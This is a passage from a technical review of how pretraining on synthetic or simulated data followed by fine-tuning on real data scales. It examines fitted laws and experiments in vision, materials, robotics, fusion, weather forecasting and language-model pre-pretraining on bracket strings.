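In the table, sixteen times as many real examples halve every error, including the floor, because the effects of synthetic and real data multiply. This depends on fine-tuning all the weights, which lets enough real data correct any fault in the pretrained weights. Frozen layers keep their faults, as in Tahir and colleagues' deep linear networks. Theorists who study frozen features therefore get a sum, such as An^−½ + Bs^−½, in which more real data reduces only the second term.

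Mikami and colleagues also proved an upper bound with the product form, for a wide two-layer network whose real task is the synthetic task plus an extra function. This supports the law only loosely, because the proof assumes that both phases have the same inputs and a penalty holds the weights near their pretrained values. The constant that corresponds to g also shrinks to zero as the network gets wider, so the theorem doesn't explain a plateau that comes from the domain gap.

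### The experiments

For the main experiments, the team rendered a room containing about ten objects, drawn from 172 3D models, with random lighting, camera positions, and wall and floor textures. They pretrained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on one of four tasks: detecting the objects, labelling every pixel, listing the objects present, or estimating which way each surface faces. The synthetic sets ranged from 1,000 to 64,000 images, each twice the size of the one before. Every run on a task had the same number of training steps, so larger sets didn't get longer training.

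The real phase used 1% of three standard collections: about 12,000 ImageNet photographs for classification, 1,000 from COCO for detection and 200 from ADE20K for pixel labelling. The law fitted most of the twelve combinations closely, and it still fitted when object-detection pretraining was extended to 1.28 million images.

The transfer gap fell roughly as a power of model size across five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. It also tended to be smaller when the images were more varied, with several objects instead of one, random lights or random backgrounds. However, the error fell more slowly with n for more varied images, presumably because a network needs more examples to learn them.

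Textured objects were an exception, with a larger gap than plain ones. The team suspects the networks learned to recognise these objects by texture rather than by shape, when shape would have been more useful on photographs. But the 58 plain objects were all industrial parts, so the two sets differed in the kind of object as well as in texture.

The close fits are weaker evidence than they look. When the amount of real data is fixed, the law reduces to Dn^−a + C, where C is the transfer gap, and different pairs of D and a can give almost the same curve. For example, if C is 0.5, then D = 0.5 with a = 0.4 and D = 1 with a = 0.5 both give an error of 0.532 at 1,000 synthetic images, and they give 0.506 and 0.504 at 64,000. The team got stable estimates by fixing D at 0.48 in every setting, even though D should vary with the amount of real data.

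They also fitted the full law to runs with 2% to 64% of ImageNet, and it matched all the errors well with a = 0.544, b = 0.322, g = 0.478 and d = 41.8. At 1,000 synthetic images, n^−a is only 0.023, which is small compared with g, so going from there to infinitely many would lower the error by less than 5%. The fit is good evidence for how the formula relates error to the amount of real data, but it hardly tests the effect of the amount of synthetic data.

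### Comparing the law with the real-only baseline

At n = 0 the term n^−a is infinite, so the law gives an infinite error for training on real data alone, which contradicts its third requirement. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) avoids this by replacing n with n + 1, which gives a real-only error of 0.11 in the example above. But adding 1 is arbitrary, and with the ImageNet fit it gives an impossible result, in which a model trained only on 2% of ImageNet is wrong on 235% of the photographs. Finding out whether pretraining helps therefore requires measuring the real-only error directly.

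The product form raises a deeper problem. By the third requirement the baseline's error is Bs^−b, so the two-phase error divided by the baseline's is

d(g + n^−a)/B

and s has cancelled out. A synthetic phase that halves the error with 100 real examples would have to halve it with a million too, and one that does harm would do the same proportional harm at every size. Mikami and colleagues argue that pretraining contributes relatively little when real data are plentiful. In their formula, though, the gain shrinks only in absolute terms, along with the error itself.

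Measured ratios do change with s. *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields*, a 2025 paper, studies models that predict the forces between atoms. The researchers pretrained on 174,000 labels from a quantum calculation that takes little compute and fine-tuned on labels from a much more accurate one. Pretraining cut the error by 92% with 1,000 accurate labels and by 70% with 100,000.

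The ratio between the errors from two generators also changes with the amount of real data, though it should stay fixed under the law. Petrosyan, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cheap Synthetic Pretraining Improves Indoor Radio-Map Prediction*, trained networks to predict how a wireless signal weakens across a building. They pretrained some networks on data from a simulator that followed up to five reflections of the signal, and others on data from a version that followed none. On one task, the simulator with reflections gave a 19% lower error after fine-tuning on 60 accurate maps, but there was no difference after fine-tuning on 1,500.

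Adding an irreducible error to the formula can account for some of this, because the ratio between two curves approaches one as they near the same floor. Noise in the real labels has a similar effect in Li and Zou's analysis, where it adds the same variance to both runs. Neither makes the curves cross, so the law can't describe an advantage that turns into a disadvantage as real data grow, as in the two-direction example earlier. It also can't describe the harm that Li and Zou found from adding more data from a poor teacher, since L always falls as n rises.

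### Can pretraining make the error fall faster?

The law also assumes that b is the same with and without a synthetic phase. Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli worked out when this is true for linear regression with the same true rule in both phases, in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026). In their model, the variance of the inputs along the k-th direction is k^−p in the first data set and k^−q in the second.

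Error falls at a faster rate with two-phase training than with either data set alone only if q exceeds p by more than 1 and the first set grows more slowly than the second, though not too slowly. In the simulated case, p is 2 and q is 6. If the first set grows as s^0.8, the error falls as s^−0.95 with both phases, s^−0.88 with the second set alone, and s^−0.80 with the first set alone.

This window matters little when synthetic data is plentiful. If the synthetic set grows at least as fast as the real set, it achieves the best rate by itself, because the theory assumes no label mismatch. If the synthetic set's size is fixed, the rate is the same as without it. It is therefore reasonable to assume a constant b when someone generates one synthetic set and then collects more real data, at least when the synthetic labels are right.

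Shabanzadeh and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-2, a small language model, using educational web text for the first phase and Python code for the second. With a fixed amount of web text, pretraining gave a lower loss when there was little code, but training on code alone gradually caught up as the amount of code grew. When the amount of web text grew along with the code, the pretrained model's loss could fall faster, mostly at small sizes and after a single pass over the code, though further passes weakened that advantage.

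### Measuring the gain in data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, express the gain as an amount of data instead of a difference in error. Their "effective data transferred" is the extra target data that a model of the same size would need, when trained from scratch, to match the pretrained one. They measured it for language models that they pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned on Python code. Both data sets were real, but the measure works equally well for a synthetic first phase. Their results fitted

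D_T = k(D_F)^α N^β

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N is the number of parameters (weights). For pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38, with data measured in characters.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a data transfer, D_T, of about 142 million characters, or 470 times the fine-tuning data. The measured curves give a ratio closer to 1,000. With ten times as much Python (3 million characters), D_T rises by only about half, to 215 million characters, or 72 times the fine-tuning data.

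The product law implies something different. Setting the two-phase error equal to the real-only error at a larger real data set shows that pretraining multiplies the real data by

[B/(d(g + n^−a))]^(1/b)

which again doesn't depend on s. (Barnett derives a version of this with the fraction upside down.) In the worked example, with 10,000 synthetic examples and the baseline error of 0.11, the multiplier is 10^4. A tenfold cut in error is worth ten thousand times as much data because b is small. The same arithmetic means that a modest gain in accuracy can correspond to a large saving in labels, so it matters which of the two a paper reports.

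In a 2025 chemistry study, *Transfer learning of GW-Bethe-Salpeter Equation excitation energies*, researchers pretrained a model on electron energies from a calculation that takes little compute, then fine-tuned it on energies from one that takes a lot. The model needed at most a third as much of the compute-heavy data as a model trained from scratch to perform equally well.

Mikami and colleagues vary the amount of pretraining data and find where adding more stops helping, while Hernandez and colleagues keep the pretraining data fixed and vary the amount of real data and the model size. Hernandez and colleagues' formula holds only when the amount of real data is at most a tenth of what a model would need to come within about 1% of its best loss. With far more real data, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, which the team calls ossification. The effective data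 transferred is then negative, which the formula can't produce because it multiplies positive numbers.

### Language and materials science

Results from other fields support the plateau more than the product form. Barnett fine-tuned 15 pretraining checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on five kinds of text, in 750 runs, and fitted the law to the results with an irreducible error added. The exponent a stayed between 0.61 and 0.76, but g varied from 0.17 for mathematics papers to 2.57 for biographies from a fictional world.

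For a cat genome, g was only 0.55, although DNA has little in common with the mostly English pretraining text. Barnett attributes this to the genome having so little learnable structure that little is left to gain after pretraining. A small g therefore doesn't show that two distributions are similar. He also reports that no alternative formula predicted held-out runs much better, but the five versions he lists are all products, so the comparison doesn't test the product against a sum.

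In materials science, the target data come from laboratory measurements, each of which may require making a new material. In *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024) pretrained networks on the simulated properties of about 70,000 polymers and fine-tuned them on measured properties. They had measurements of density for 607 polymers, refractive index for 234, heat capacity for 104 and thermal conductivity for 39.

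Pretraining beat the real-only baseline on all four properties. The errors for density and refractive index kept falling up to the largest number of simulations. The improvement slowed after about 10,000 simulations for heat capacity and stopped for thermal conductivity. The simulator is accurate for density and refractive index, but it overestimates heat capacity because it ignores quantum effects, and its thermal conductivity values have large random fluctuations.

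The fitted plateaus are much less certain than this pattern. For refractive index, the fitted error is 0.0684n^−0.0145 with a plateau of practically zero, which sounds as if more simulation could remove the error altogether. With so small an exponent, halving the error would take about 6 × 10^20 times as many simulations. For density, a fit to the number of simulations alone also put the plateau near zero. But when the team varied the number of experiments m as well, they got

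error = (0.0192 + 0.338n^−0.265)m^−0.239 + 0.0535

With 601 experiments, this fit has a plateau of 0.058, and the error has already fallen to 0.061. So one fit suggests that more simulations can keep reducing the error indefinitely, while the other suggests that they can barely reduce it further.

The second formula also gives the number of new simulations that would lower the density error as much as one more experiment. That number is 221 at the largest data sizes but about 25 with only 10,000 simulations, because each new simulation lowers the error more when there are fewer of them. The choice of which to buy next should therefore depend on their relative price, and the answer will change as the database grows.

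When Minami and colleagues trained on simulated and measured data together to predict how well polymers mix with solvents, more data of either kind made additional data of the other kind more valuable, not less valuable as under the product law. Materials also differed greatly, which the average does not show. The error fell steeply for polystyrenes and hardly at all for polyacrylamides, although the polyacrylamide result is uncertain because there were only 29 measurements.

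Yoshida, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications*, extended the simulations to more than 100,000 polymers. They tested all 2,623 pairings of 43 simulated properties with 61 measured ones and found significant scaling in some pairs but not others. They take the results as support for the principle that "more is better", but whether it holds for a particular property still needs checking.

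### Forecasting from pilot runs

A few small runs can help to decide whether to generate more data or change the generator. Suppose the error after fine-tuning is 0.020 with 100 synthetic examples, 0.015 with 400 and 0.0125 with 1,600. The first quadrupling reduced the error by 0.005, and the second reduced it by half as much. If the gains keep halving with each quadrupling, the remaining gains will total 0.0025 and the error will approach 0.010.

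A project that needs an error of 0.012 should generate more data, and about 2,500 examples would be enough. A project that needs 0.009 requires a better generator, a larger network or more real data (in the worked example, about 15,200 real examples instead of 10,000), because more data from the same generator won't lower the error that far. The plateau can also be low enough while a is so small that getting close to it would take an impractical amount of synthetic data, as with refractive index.

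The method is weak because the plateau lies outside the measured range. If chance had moved the last score by 4%, to 0.0130 or 0.0120, the same calculation would have put the plateau at 0.0117 or 0.0075. Those two estimates would lead to opposite advice for the project that needs 0.009. Differences of that size between random seeds are common, so pilot runs need repeating, and the largest run should be as large as the budget allows.

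Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed a related kind of forecast, which predicts a language model's performance on particular tasks from its pretraining loss. The expected trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter it completely.

Petrosyan and colleagues tested how well smaller runs, like those in a pilot, predict the error of larger ones. They pretrained two networks on up to 128 million simulated radio maps and fine-tuned them on five tasks, whose targets came from a slower and more accurate simulator. They fitted a power law with a plateau to the runs with 2 to 16 million maps and used it to predict the average error at 32, 64 and 128 million. The predictions were off by 3.3% on average for one network and 7.1% for the other.

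Those errors are small, but the quantity being predicted was not changing much. Assuming no improvement after 16 million maps would have given errors of about 4.2% and 10.5%. The fit also predicted steady improvement, whereas the first network did best at 64 million maps and the second at 32 million, and both were worse at 128 million. With only one pretraining run per network, nobody can tell whether they got worse by chance or because of the additional synthetic data.

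## How much does training on simulated data first help, and which features of the simulator matter?

It takes a direct comparison with a model trained only on real data to tell whether a simulator is worth building, because a fitted curve can't show that. Researchers have run such comparisons for robot arms, medical imaging, fusion experiments and weather forecasts. In one study, a robot had nine times as many successes when it was trained first in simulation. In another, the pretrained model's forecasts were useful only half as far ahead as those of the model trained only on real data. Some of the largest differences may come partly from unequal amounts of real data.

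### Large gains from few real examples

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a cheap 3D-printed robot arm to pick up a chess king from one square and stand it on another, with both squares named in the instruction (such as e4 and a5). A grasp a few millimetres off topples the piece. Every policy (the network that turns camera images into movements) started from π0.5, a 4.1-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on images, language and data from other robots, but not on data from this arm.

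The simulator copies the arm's joints and motors, the position of the board, the shape of the king and the views of the two cameras. A scripted expert performs the moves. It imitates a human operator by reaching with a random aiming error, correcting after a delay, and trying again if it misses, because an ordinary motion planner would make a move the same way every time. A policy trained on 10,000 of these moves succeeded in 64% of simulated trials.

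To collect real data, one of the researchers steered the arm through 259 successful moves, about half an hour of motion. The team then fine-tuned on 32, 128 or 256 of these moves, starting from either the simulation-trained weights or the original π0.5 weights. Each policy attempted the same 25 test moves on the real arm.

| Real demonstrations | Updates in the real phase | Successes with simulation first | Successes without |
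|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2,000 | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| 128 | 45,000 | 18 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| 256 | 15,000 | 14 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| 256 | 45,000 | 14 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| 256 | 75,000 | 17 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

The result with 128 demonstrations is the most convincing, because the gap between 18 and 2 successes in 25 trials each is 64 percentage points, far too large to be luck in the trials. The gap between 14 and 10 successes is only 16 points, and the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 14 points with this many trials. The team trained each policy only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs. The three comparisons with 256 demonstrations aren't independent, because they branch off the same two training runs.

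The result with 32 demonstrations is weaker than it looks, because the policy without a simulated phase may have failed for lack of training rather than lack of data. It had only 2,000 updates, while the policy it was compared with had already had 237,000 updates on simulated data. In the simulated experiments, no policy that started from π0.5 succeeded with fewer than about 4,000 updates, even with 10,000 demonstrations.

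The simulated phase helped the arm both find the right square and grasp the piece. With 128 real demonstrations, the policy that had this phase touched the king in 25 trials and gripped it in 24, while the policy without it touched the king in 15 and gripped it in 8. With twice as many demonstrations, the policy without the simulated phase touched the king in 23 trials but gripped it in only 13 to 17. So the arm learned fairly quickly from real data where a named square is, but took longer to learn to grasp accurately. Some of the benefit may come from familiarity with a new arm, which simulated practice on another task might also have provided. None of the ten policies trained only in simulation or on a mixture of simulated and real data, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the simulated data from the benefit of training on it first.

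Laufer and colleagues' ankle study found a smaller gain, but used ten seeds for every run. The team trained on one leg and tested on the other for the two anatomical preparations (174 poses), and trained and tested on different people for the 18 volunteers (108 poses). It didn't X-ray the volunteers, so it gave the textbook pose the best grade and two deliberately wrong poses the worst. Ranking a volunteer's good pose clearly ahead of both bad ones is therefore a more trustworthy test of a network than reproducing the grades.

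| Test | Random start | ImageNet start | Synthetic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparations: grade within half a point | about 79% | 77.4% | 90.5% |
| Preparations: X-ray usable or not | 89.1% | 84.2% | 92.8% |
| Volunteers: grade within half a point | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Volunteers: good pose clearly ahead | 63.6% | 65.6% | 71.9% |

The table gives the best synthetic variant for the volunteers and, for the preparations, the one with the highest grade accuracy, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of synthetic pretraining. Pretraining on a few thousand suitable simulated poses helped more than pretraining on ImageNet's huge collection of real photographs. ImageNet weights were little or no better than random ones, probably because depth images record distances, while ImageNet photographs record colours and textures.

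Most of the benefit of synthetic pretraining, however, appeared only after all the weights had adapted to real images. When the team retrained only the network's last layer on the preparations, 53.6% of grades were correct to within half a point with the best synthetic pretraining, compared with 47.1% with ImageNet pretraining and 42.8% with random weights.

### Simulations built from the real data

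Like Moroianu and colleagues' generated X-rays, simulations can carry information from real data that the baseline wasn't trained on, as a study of nuclear fusion shows. Operators of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, can't observe the plasma's shape directly, so they infer it from magnetic sensors outside the plasma. The standard program, EFIT, does this by solving an equation for the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic force. This takes between 0.1 and 2 seconds for each moment, which is too slow for live control.

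He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Tokamak Equilibrium Reconstruction Under Limited Experimental Data*, trained a network to do the same job in about 0.04 milliseconds. It takes 69 inputs, mostly sensor readings and coil currents, and predicts the magnetic flux at 4,225 points. The labels for real data are EFIT's reconstructions of discharges (single runs) of the British tokamak MAST.

The team tested the network on randomly chosen discharges, on plasma shapes that were rare in the training data, and on a 2013 campaign after training on data from 2005 to 2010. The table shows normalised error in percent, averaged over three seeds, with the real-only baseline before each arrow and two-phase training after it.

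| Share of real training data | Random discharges | Rare shapes | Later campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.48 → 1.08 | 5.38 → 2.29 | 6.42 → 2.31 |
| 5% | 1.11 → 0.97 | 2.45 → 1.71 | 3.80 → 2.33 |
| 25% | 0.77 → 0.82 | 2.07 → 1.72 | 3.24 → 2.25 |
| 50% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 2.03 → 1.67 | 2.79 → 2.38 |
| 100% | 0.66 → 0.69 | 2.01 → 1.86 | 2.49 → 2.20 |

On the later campaign, a network pretrained on simulated data and fine-tuned on 1% of the real training data (about 60 discharges) made smaller errors than one trained on all of the roughly 6,000 real discharges. On random discharges, pretraining no longer helped once a quarter of the real data was available, and the pretrained network then did slightly worse. With only three seeds, that small difference could be due to chance.

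The 1% row seems to show that simulation can replace 99% of the labels. But the team made each synthetic example as follows:

1. Take one moment of a real discharge, together with EFIT's reconstruction of it.
2. Describe it by 16 numbers: ten coil currents and six coefficients for the profiles of pressure and current.
3. Shift these numbers slightly, by at most a tenth of a standard deviation along each of the eight main directions in which real discharges vary.
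4. Solve the plasma equation for the new numbers and calculate what the sensors would read.

Each synthetic example is therefore a close variation on a real, labelled one. The team made these variations from the whole real training set and used all of them even for the networks that it fine-tuned on 1% of that set. So those networks had indirectly drawn on EFIT's reconstructions of some 6,000 discharges, while the baseline had drawn on only 60. In practice, a team would fine-tune on 60 labelled discharges only if it had no others, as it might with a new tokamak, and it could then make variations only of those 60.

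The 1% row still shows that a network trained on calculated sensor readings needs only a few discharges to adapt to real readings. To find out how many labels the method saves, the team would have to generate the synthetic data from the same 1% that the baseline receives.

The bottom row is the only one in which both networks use the same discharges. In that row, pretraining on synthetic data made no clear difference on random discharges, but lowered the average error by 7% on rare shapes and by about 11% on the later campaign. The reduction on rare shapes (0.15) is smaller than the standard deviation between the pretrained runs (0.27). The reduction on the later campaign (0.29) is about twice the corresponding standard deviation, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds.

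### Forecasting the weather weeks ahead

Weather forecasters have a better-controlled version of the same idea. In place of direct observations, they usually use ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining measurements with a forecasting model. It contains a vast number of examples of how the weather changes over six hours, but far fewer independent examples of how it changes over four weeks, because the slow patterns that matter at that timescale, such as ocean temperatures, persist for a long time.

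Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, used a model trained on plentiful short-range examples to generate scarce long-range ones. They took DLESyM, a neural network trained on reanalysis data to forecast the weather in short steps, and ran it for 90 simulated years from each of 200 starting dates. After discarding unstable runs and setting some aside for validation, they had about 11,000 simulated years for training. The simulation took four hours on 96 graphics processors. They then trained a second network on this data to predict, in a single step, the average temperature of a week four weeks ahead, and fine-tuned it on ERA5 data from 1980 to 2016.

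The baseline, an identical network trained from scratch on ERA5, soon overfitted. The pretrained network reached a lower validation loss and made better forecasts for 2018 to 2022. Both networks had the same long ERA5 record, whereas the tokamak study withheld some real data from its baseline. A smaller flaw in this comparison is that the team froze most of the pretrained weights during fine-tuning, which by itself limits overfitting. The improvement was modest in practical terms, since at four weeks even the best methods barely beat a forecast of the usual weather for the time of year.

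The team repeated the experiment with a linear model, which comes close to the regression theory. It describes a temperature map as a sum of K standard patterns, starting with those that vary most, and a matrix G converts the pattern strengths of one week into a forecast for four weeks later. The team first fitted a matrix to the simulations, G_sim, and then chose the G that minimises

average squared error on ERA5 + λ‖G − G_sim‖²

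The second term penalises distance from the simulation-trained matrix, much as fine-tuning with a small learning rate keeps the weights near their starting point. Raising λ from zero to a very large value shifts the fit from using only the real data to using only the simulations. An intermediate value gave the best forecasts on held-back years, and the resulting model also beat the ERA5-only version in the final test. ERA5 alone supported only 50 patterns before the model overfitted, but with the simulations it could use 350. Wu and colleagues' analysis of linear regression would suggest that a little real data determines the directions that vary most, while the synthetic data help with the rest.

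Simulations based on physical equations have given less consistent results. In *SimCast-S2S*, Dang and Mamalakis (2026) forecast rainfall three to four weeks ahead. Their synthetic data came from 28 runs of the climate model CESM2 with different starting conditions. Training used the years 1950 to 2000 from each run, about 1,400 simulated years in total, compared with 71 years of ERA5 for fine-tuning. They compared their own generative model, also called SimCast-S2S, with three sizes each of two standard image networks, the CNN and the U-Net. The table gives average errors for 2021 to 2025 in hundredths of a standard deviation.

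| Network | Simulation only | Real data only | Simulation, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCast-S2S | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Small CNN | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Medium CNN | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| Large CNN | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Small U-Net | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Medium U-Net | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Large U-Net | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.33 |

Two-phase training did better than training on real data alone for five of the seven networks, and worse for the small and large CNNs. It improved SimCast-S2S by 5%, but the gain over the best real-only network, the small CNN at 1.34, was 3%. The European weather centre's physics-based system scored 1.32.

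Fine-tuning lowered SimCast-S2S's error by only 0.02 and slightly raised the error of four other networks, so most of the skill came from the simulations. Each score has a spread of about 0.06 to 0.08 across test dates, which mostly reflects how hard each date was to forecast. It doesn't show whether the ranking would stay the same if the networks were trained again.

Pretraining on simulated data made forecasts worse in one study of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. In *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only on real ocean temperatures made useful forecasts up to 14 months ahead for 2000 to 2023. A version pretrained on CMIP6, a collection of simulations from many climate models, made useful forecasts only up to 7 months ahead. The researchers attribute the difference to errors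 in how climate models simulate El Niño.

That may be right, but the two models differed in more than pretraining. The real-only model learned from the years 1940 to 1999, and the pretrained one was fine-tuned on 1940 to 1979. The real-only model therefore had 20 more years of real data, and they were the years closest to the test period. The models also covered different parts of the Pacific on different grids, so the experiment can't show that the simulations caused the harm.

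### Errors in appearance and errors in behaviour

Designers who can't make a simulator accurate in every respect have to choose what to get right. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made a simulator wrong in one respect at a time to test which features matter. Their camera-guided robot pushes a T-shaped object across a table to a marked position.

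Changing one feature of reality at a time is hard, so the team used a second simulator in place of the real world. It had shadows, warmer light and more complete physics, and a person steered the robot in its demonstrations. The team trained each policy on 50 demonstrations from the second simulator and 2,000 from the altered one, then tested it in up to 200 trials.

| What the team changed | Largest change | Kind of gap |
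|---|---|---|
| Object colours, by a fixed amount | half of the colour scale | appearance |
| Object colours, at random | any colour at all | appearance |
| Camera angle | 45 degrees | appearance |
| Centre of mass | 6 cm, on an object 16.5 cm tall | physics |
| Goal position | 10 cm | task |
| Object | six other shapes and no T | task |

Errors in the simulator's physics and task hurt performance most, and a fixed error in colour hurt it least. A simulator with exactly the target's physics gave a success rate 15.5% higher than one with simplified physics and the correct centre of mass. Also moving the centre of mass made less difference than simplifying the physics.

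The distinction between input differences and label mismatch helps explain the pattern. A T of the wrong colour still needs the same push, so the simulated examples remain correct even though they look different. If the simulator has the wrong centre of mass or the wrong goal, the same image needs a different push, and the simulated examples train the model to make the wrong one. The comparison is rough, though, because a shift in colour and a shift in centimetres have no common scale.

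All of these runs mixed simulated and target examples throughout training. Wei and colleagues also tried simulation followed by fine-tuning, which did worse than mixing, but they didn't test the altered simulators that way. One of the mixed-training results probably doesn't carry over to two-phase training. When the simulated images matched the target's exactly but the physics did not, the success rate fell slightly, because the policy could no longer distinguish the two environments from an image. Adding an input that identified the environment restored the success rate, and exact images helped when the physics matched too. The last phase of two-phase training contains only real examples, so the policy doesn't need to distinguish the environments then, and there's no reason to make the rendering worse on purpose.

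In the tokamak study, realistic sensor noise in the synthetic data mattered a good deal without fine-tuning, but hardly at all after fine-tuning on some real data. He and colleagues made three versions of the synthetic data: one with no sensor noise, one with half the estimated noise and one with twice as much. Before fine-tuning, the network trained on noise-free data did worst on real discharges. After fine-tuning on 1% of the real data, the errors for random discharges were 1.08, 1.06 and 1.15, in the same order, and with 5% they were 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99.

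More realistic physics in the simulator can also stop helping, but only with more real data. In Petrosyan and colleagues' radio maps, the benefit of simulating reflections disappeared as the number of accurate maps grew. The chess simulator treats the arm's printed parts as rigid, although they bend by up to 2 cm. Training in simulation first still helped a great deal, perhaps because the cameras let the policy correct its aim as it moves.

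### Can variety stand in for realism?

Domain randomisation is an alternative to making a simulator more accurate. It draws settings such as the colours, lighting, camera position or friction at random for each example. Roboticists have used it since at least 2017, in the hope that a network trained under many kinds of lighting will also work under real lighting. Randomising a setting also prevents it from becoming a synthetic artefact, because a network can't learn to predict the answer from an object's colour if the two are unrelated.

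This reasoning works for settings that don't affect the correct output, but it is less convincing for hidden settings that do. Suppose the right push is s times some distance visible in the image, and s depends on the centre of mass, which the camera can't see. The true value of s is 1, but the simulator's designers believe it is 1.3. A network trained with s fixed at 1.3 learns to push 30% too hard. If the designers instead draw s uniformly between 0.8 and 1.8, a network trained on squared error learns the average push, which is still 30% too hard, and it needs more examples because the labels now vary for no visible reason. Randomising s helps if the network can infer its value, for instance from how the object moves after a first push. Otherwise the designers are better off measuring the centre of mass.

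Even for colour, the direct evidence for randomization is not very encouraging. Wei and colleagues gradually increased the randomness from nearly true colours to any colour. Performance tended to fall as visual differences grew, and with more random colours the best mixture contained a larger share of target data. However, their simulator's colours were already close to the target's, so randomizing them could bring little improvement. Including real examples in every batch also reduces the need for randomization. It is more useful when nobody knows what the real scene will look like, or when no real data are available.

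Laufer and colleagues instead varied the patient's body, expanding and shrinking the surface of each simulated ankle and adding two or three bumps to imitate swelling. When they fine-tuned on the two preparations, neither change improved grade accuracy, which was 90.5% without variation, 90.1% with varied sizes and 86.7% with bumps. On the 18 volunteers, varied sizes and bumps together gave an average error of 0.32, compared with 0.35 for varied sizes alone. None of the volunteers had swollen ankles, so the bumps can't have helped by being realistic. They may have helped because the volunteers' ankles differed more from one another than the two slim preparations did. However, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the team didn't test an unvaried simulator on the volunteers.

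The same study included a small test of whether simulated images should match the real camera's view or cover more varied views. Each real camera had its own network. Pretraining a network only on simulated images from its camera's position worked about as well as pretraining it on twice as many images from both positions. Grade accuracy on the preparations was 90.5% with the matching view and 89.0% with both.

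The evidence for variety is clearer when variety means covering more situations under the same rules. Martin and colleagues compared training on 40 consecutive simulated years with training on the same number of examples drawn at random from all 11,000 years. The random sample gave a lower validation loss than even 100 consecutive years, because neighbouring days and years resemble each other. They measured this loss on other simulated weather, so the result shows only that a random sample is a more efficient way to learn the simulator's behaviour, including any errors in its physics. Mikami and colleagues did study transfer to real photographs, and more varied images of their rendered rooms tended to leave a smaller transfer gap.

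In the chess study, Kripner and Straka randomised the expert's aim, speed and grip because they reasoned that a policy would learn too little from identical movements. They didn't train a policy on an expert without this variation, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from it.

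## Can abstract, computer-generated patterns serve as the first phase?

Unlike the simulators in the previous section, which imitate the target even where they get its colours or physics wrong, abstract generators don't imitate anything. Yet a model that first trains on strings of brackets, sorted lists or the changing cells of a grid often ends with a lower error on English or computer code. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result in vision, where Nakamura and colleagues pretrained an image network on altered copies of a single fractal. After fine-tuning, it matched networks pretrained on ImageNet.

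Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. Their second phase usually contains hundreds of millions of tokens or more, so these are not experiments with scarce data. They are still useful here because they include careful tests of what a network can carry over from meaningless patterns.

### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a language model on strings like this one before training it on English:

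`([{])}`

Every bracket that opens also closes, but the pairs may cross, as in `[ { ] }`, where the curly bracket opens inside the square pair and closes outside it. To predict what can come next, the model has to track which brackets are still open, however long ago they opened. Predicting English requires similar tracking. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet".

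The model had 160 million parameters, and its second phase used about 665 million tokens of C4, a collection of web pages. Researchers call the bracket phase "pre-pretraining" because it comes before ordinary pretraining on text. Hu and colleagues compared several languages and controls, using the first-phase length that worked best for each formal language.

| First phase | Final loss on web text |
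|---|---|
| None | 3.780 |
| Shuffled brackets, 64 kinds | 3.741 |
| Properly nested brackets, 64 kinds | 3.743 |
| Properly nested brackets, one kind | 3.760 |
| A string and its copy, such as 123123 | 3.792 |
| Random whole numbers | 3.798 |
| Random zeros and ones | 3.810 |
| More web text | 3.754 |

Language models improve so slowly with more data that a drop of 0.039 is worth a lot of text. Hu and colleagues estimate that 500 steps of shuffled brackets (33 million tokens) helped as much as about 3,600 steps of web text, out of a total of 10,000. They then trained a model with a billion parameters on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. When they trained it on brackets first, it reached the same final loss with 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, or 33% fewer.

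However, a first phase of 500 steps of extra web text (last row of the table) replaced about 3,300 later steps, nearly as many as the brackets did. The text's content is very unlikely to explain why each step replaced more than six others, so part of the saving probably comes from splitting the training into two runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule. Splitting isn't enough by itself, since random strings in the first run did harm. But shuffled brackets beat extra web text by only 0.013, less than the uncertainty of about 0.016 in each loss. For the smaller model, the safest conclusion is that brackets were about as good as the same amount of extra text, which would still make them useful to somebody who has no extra text.

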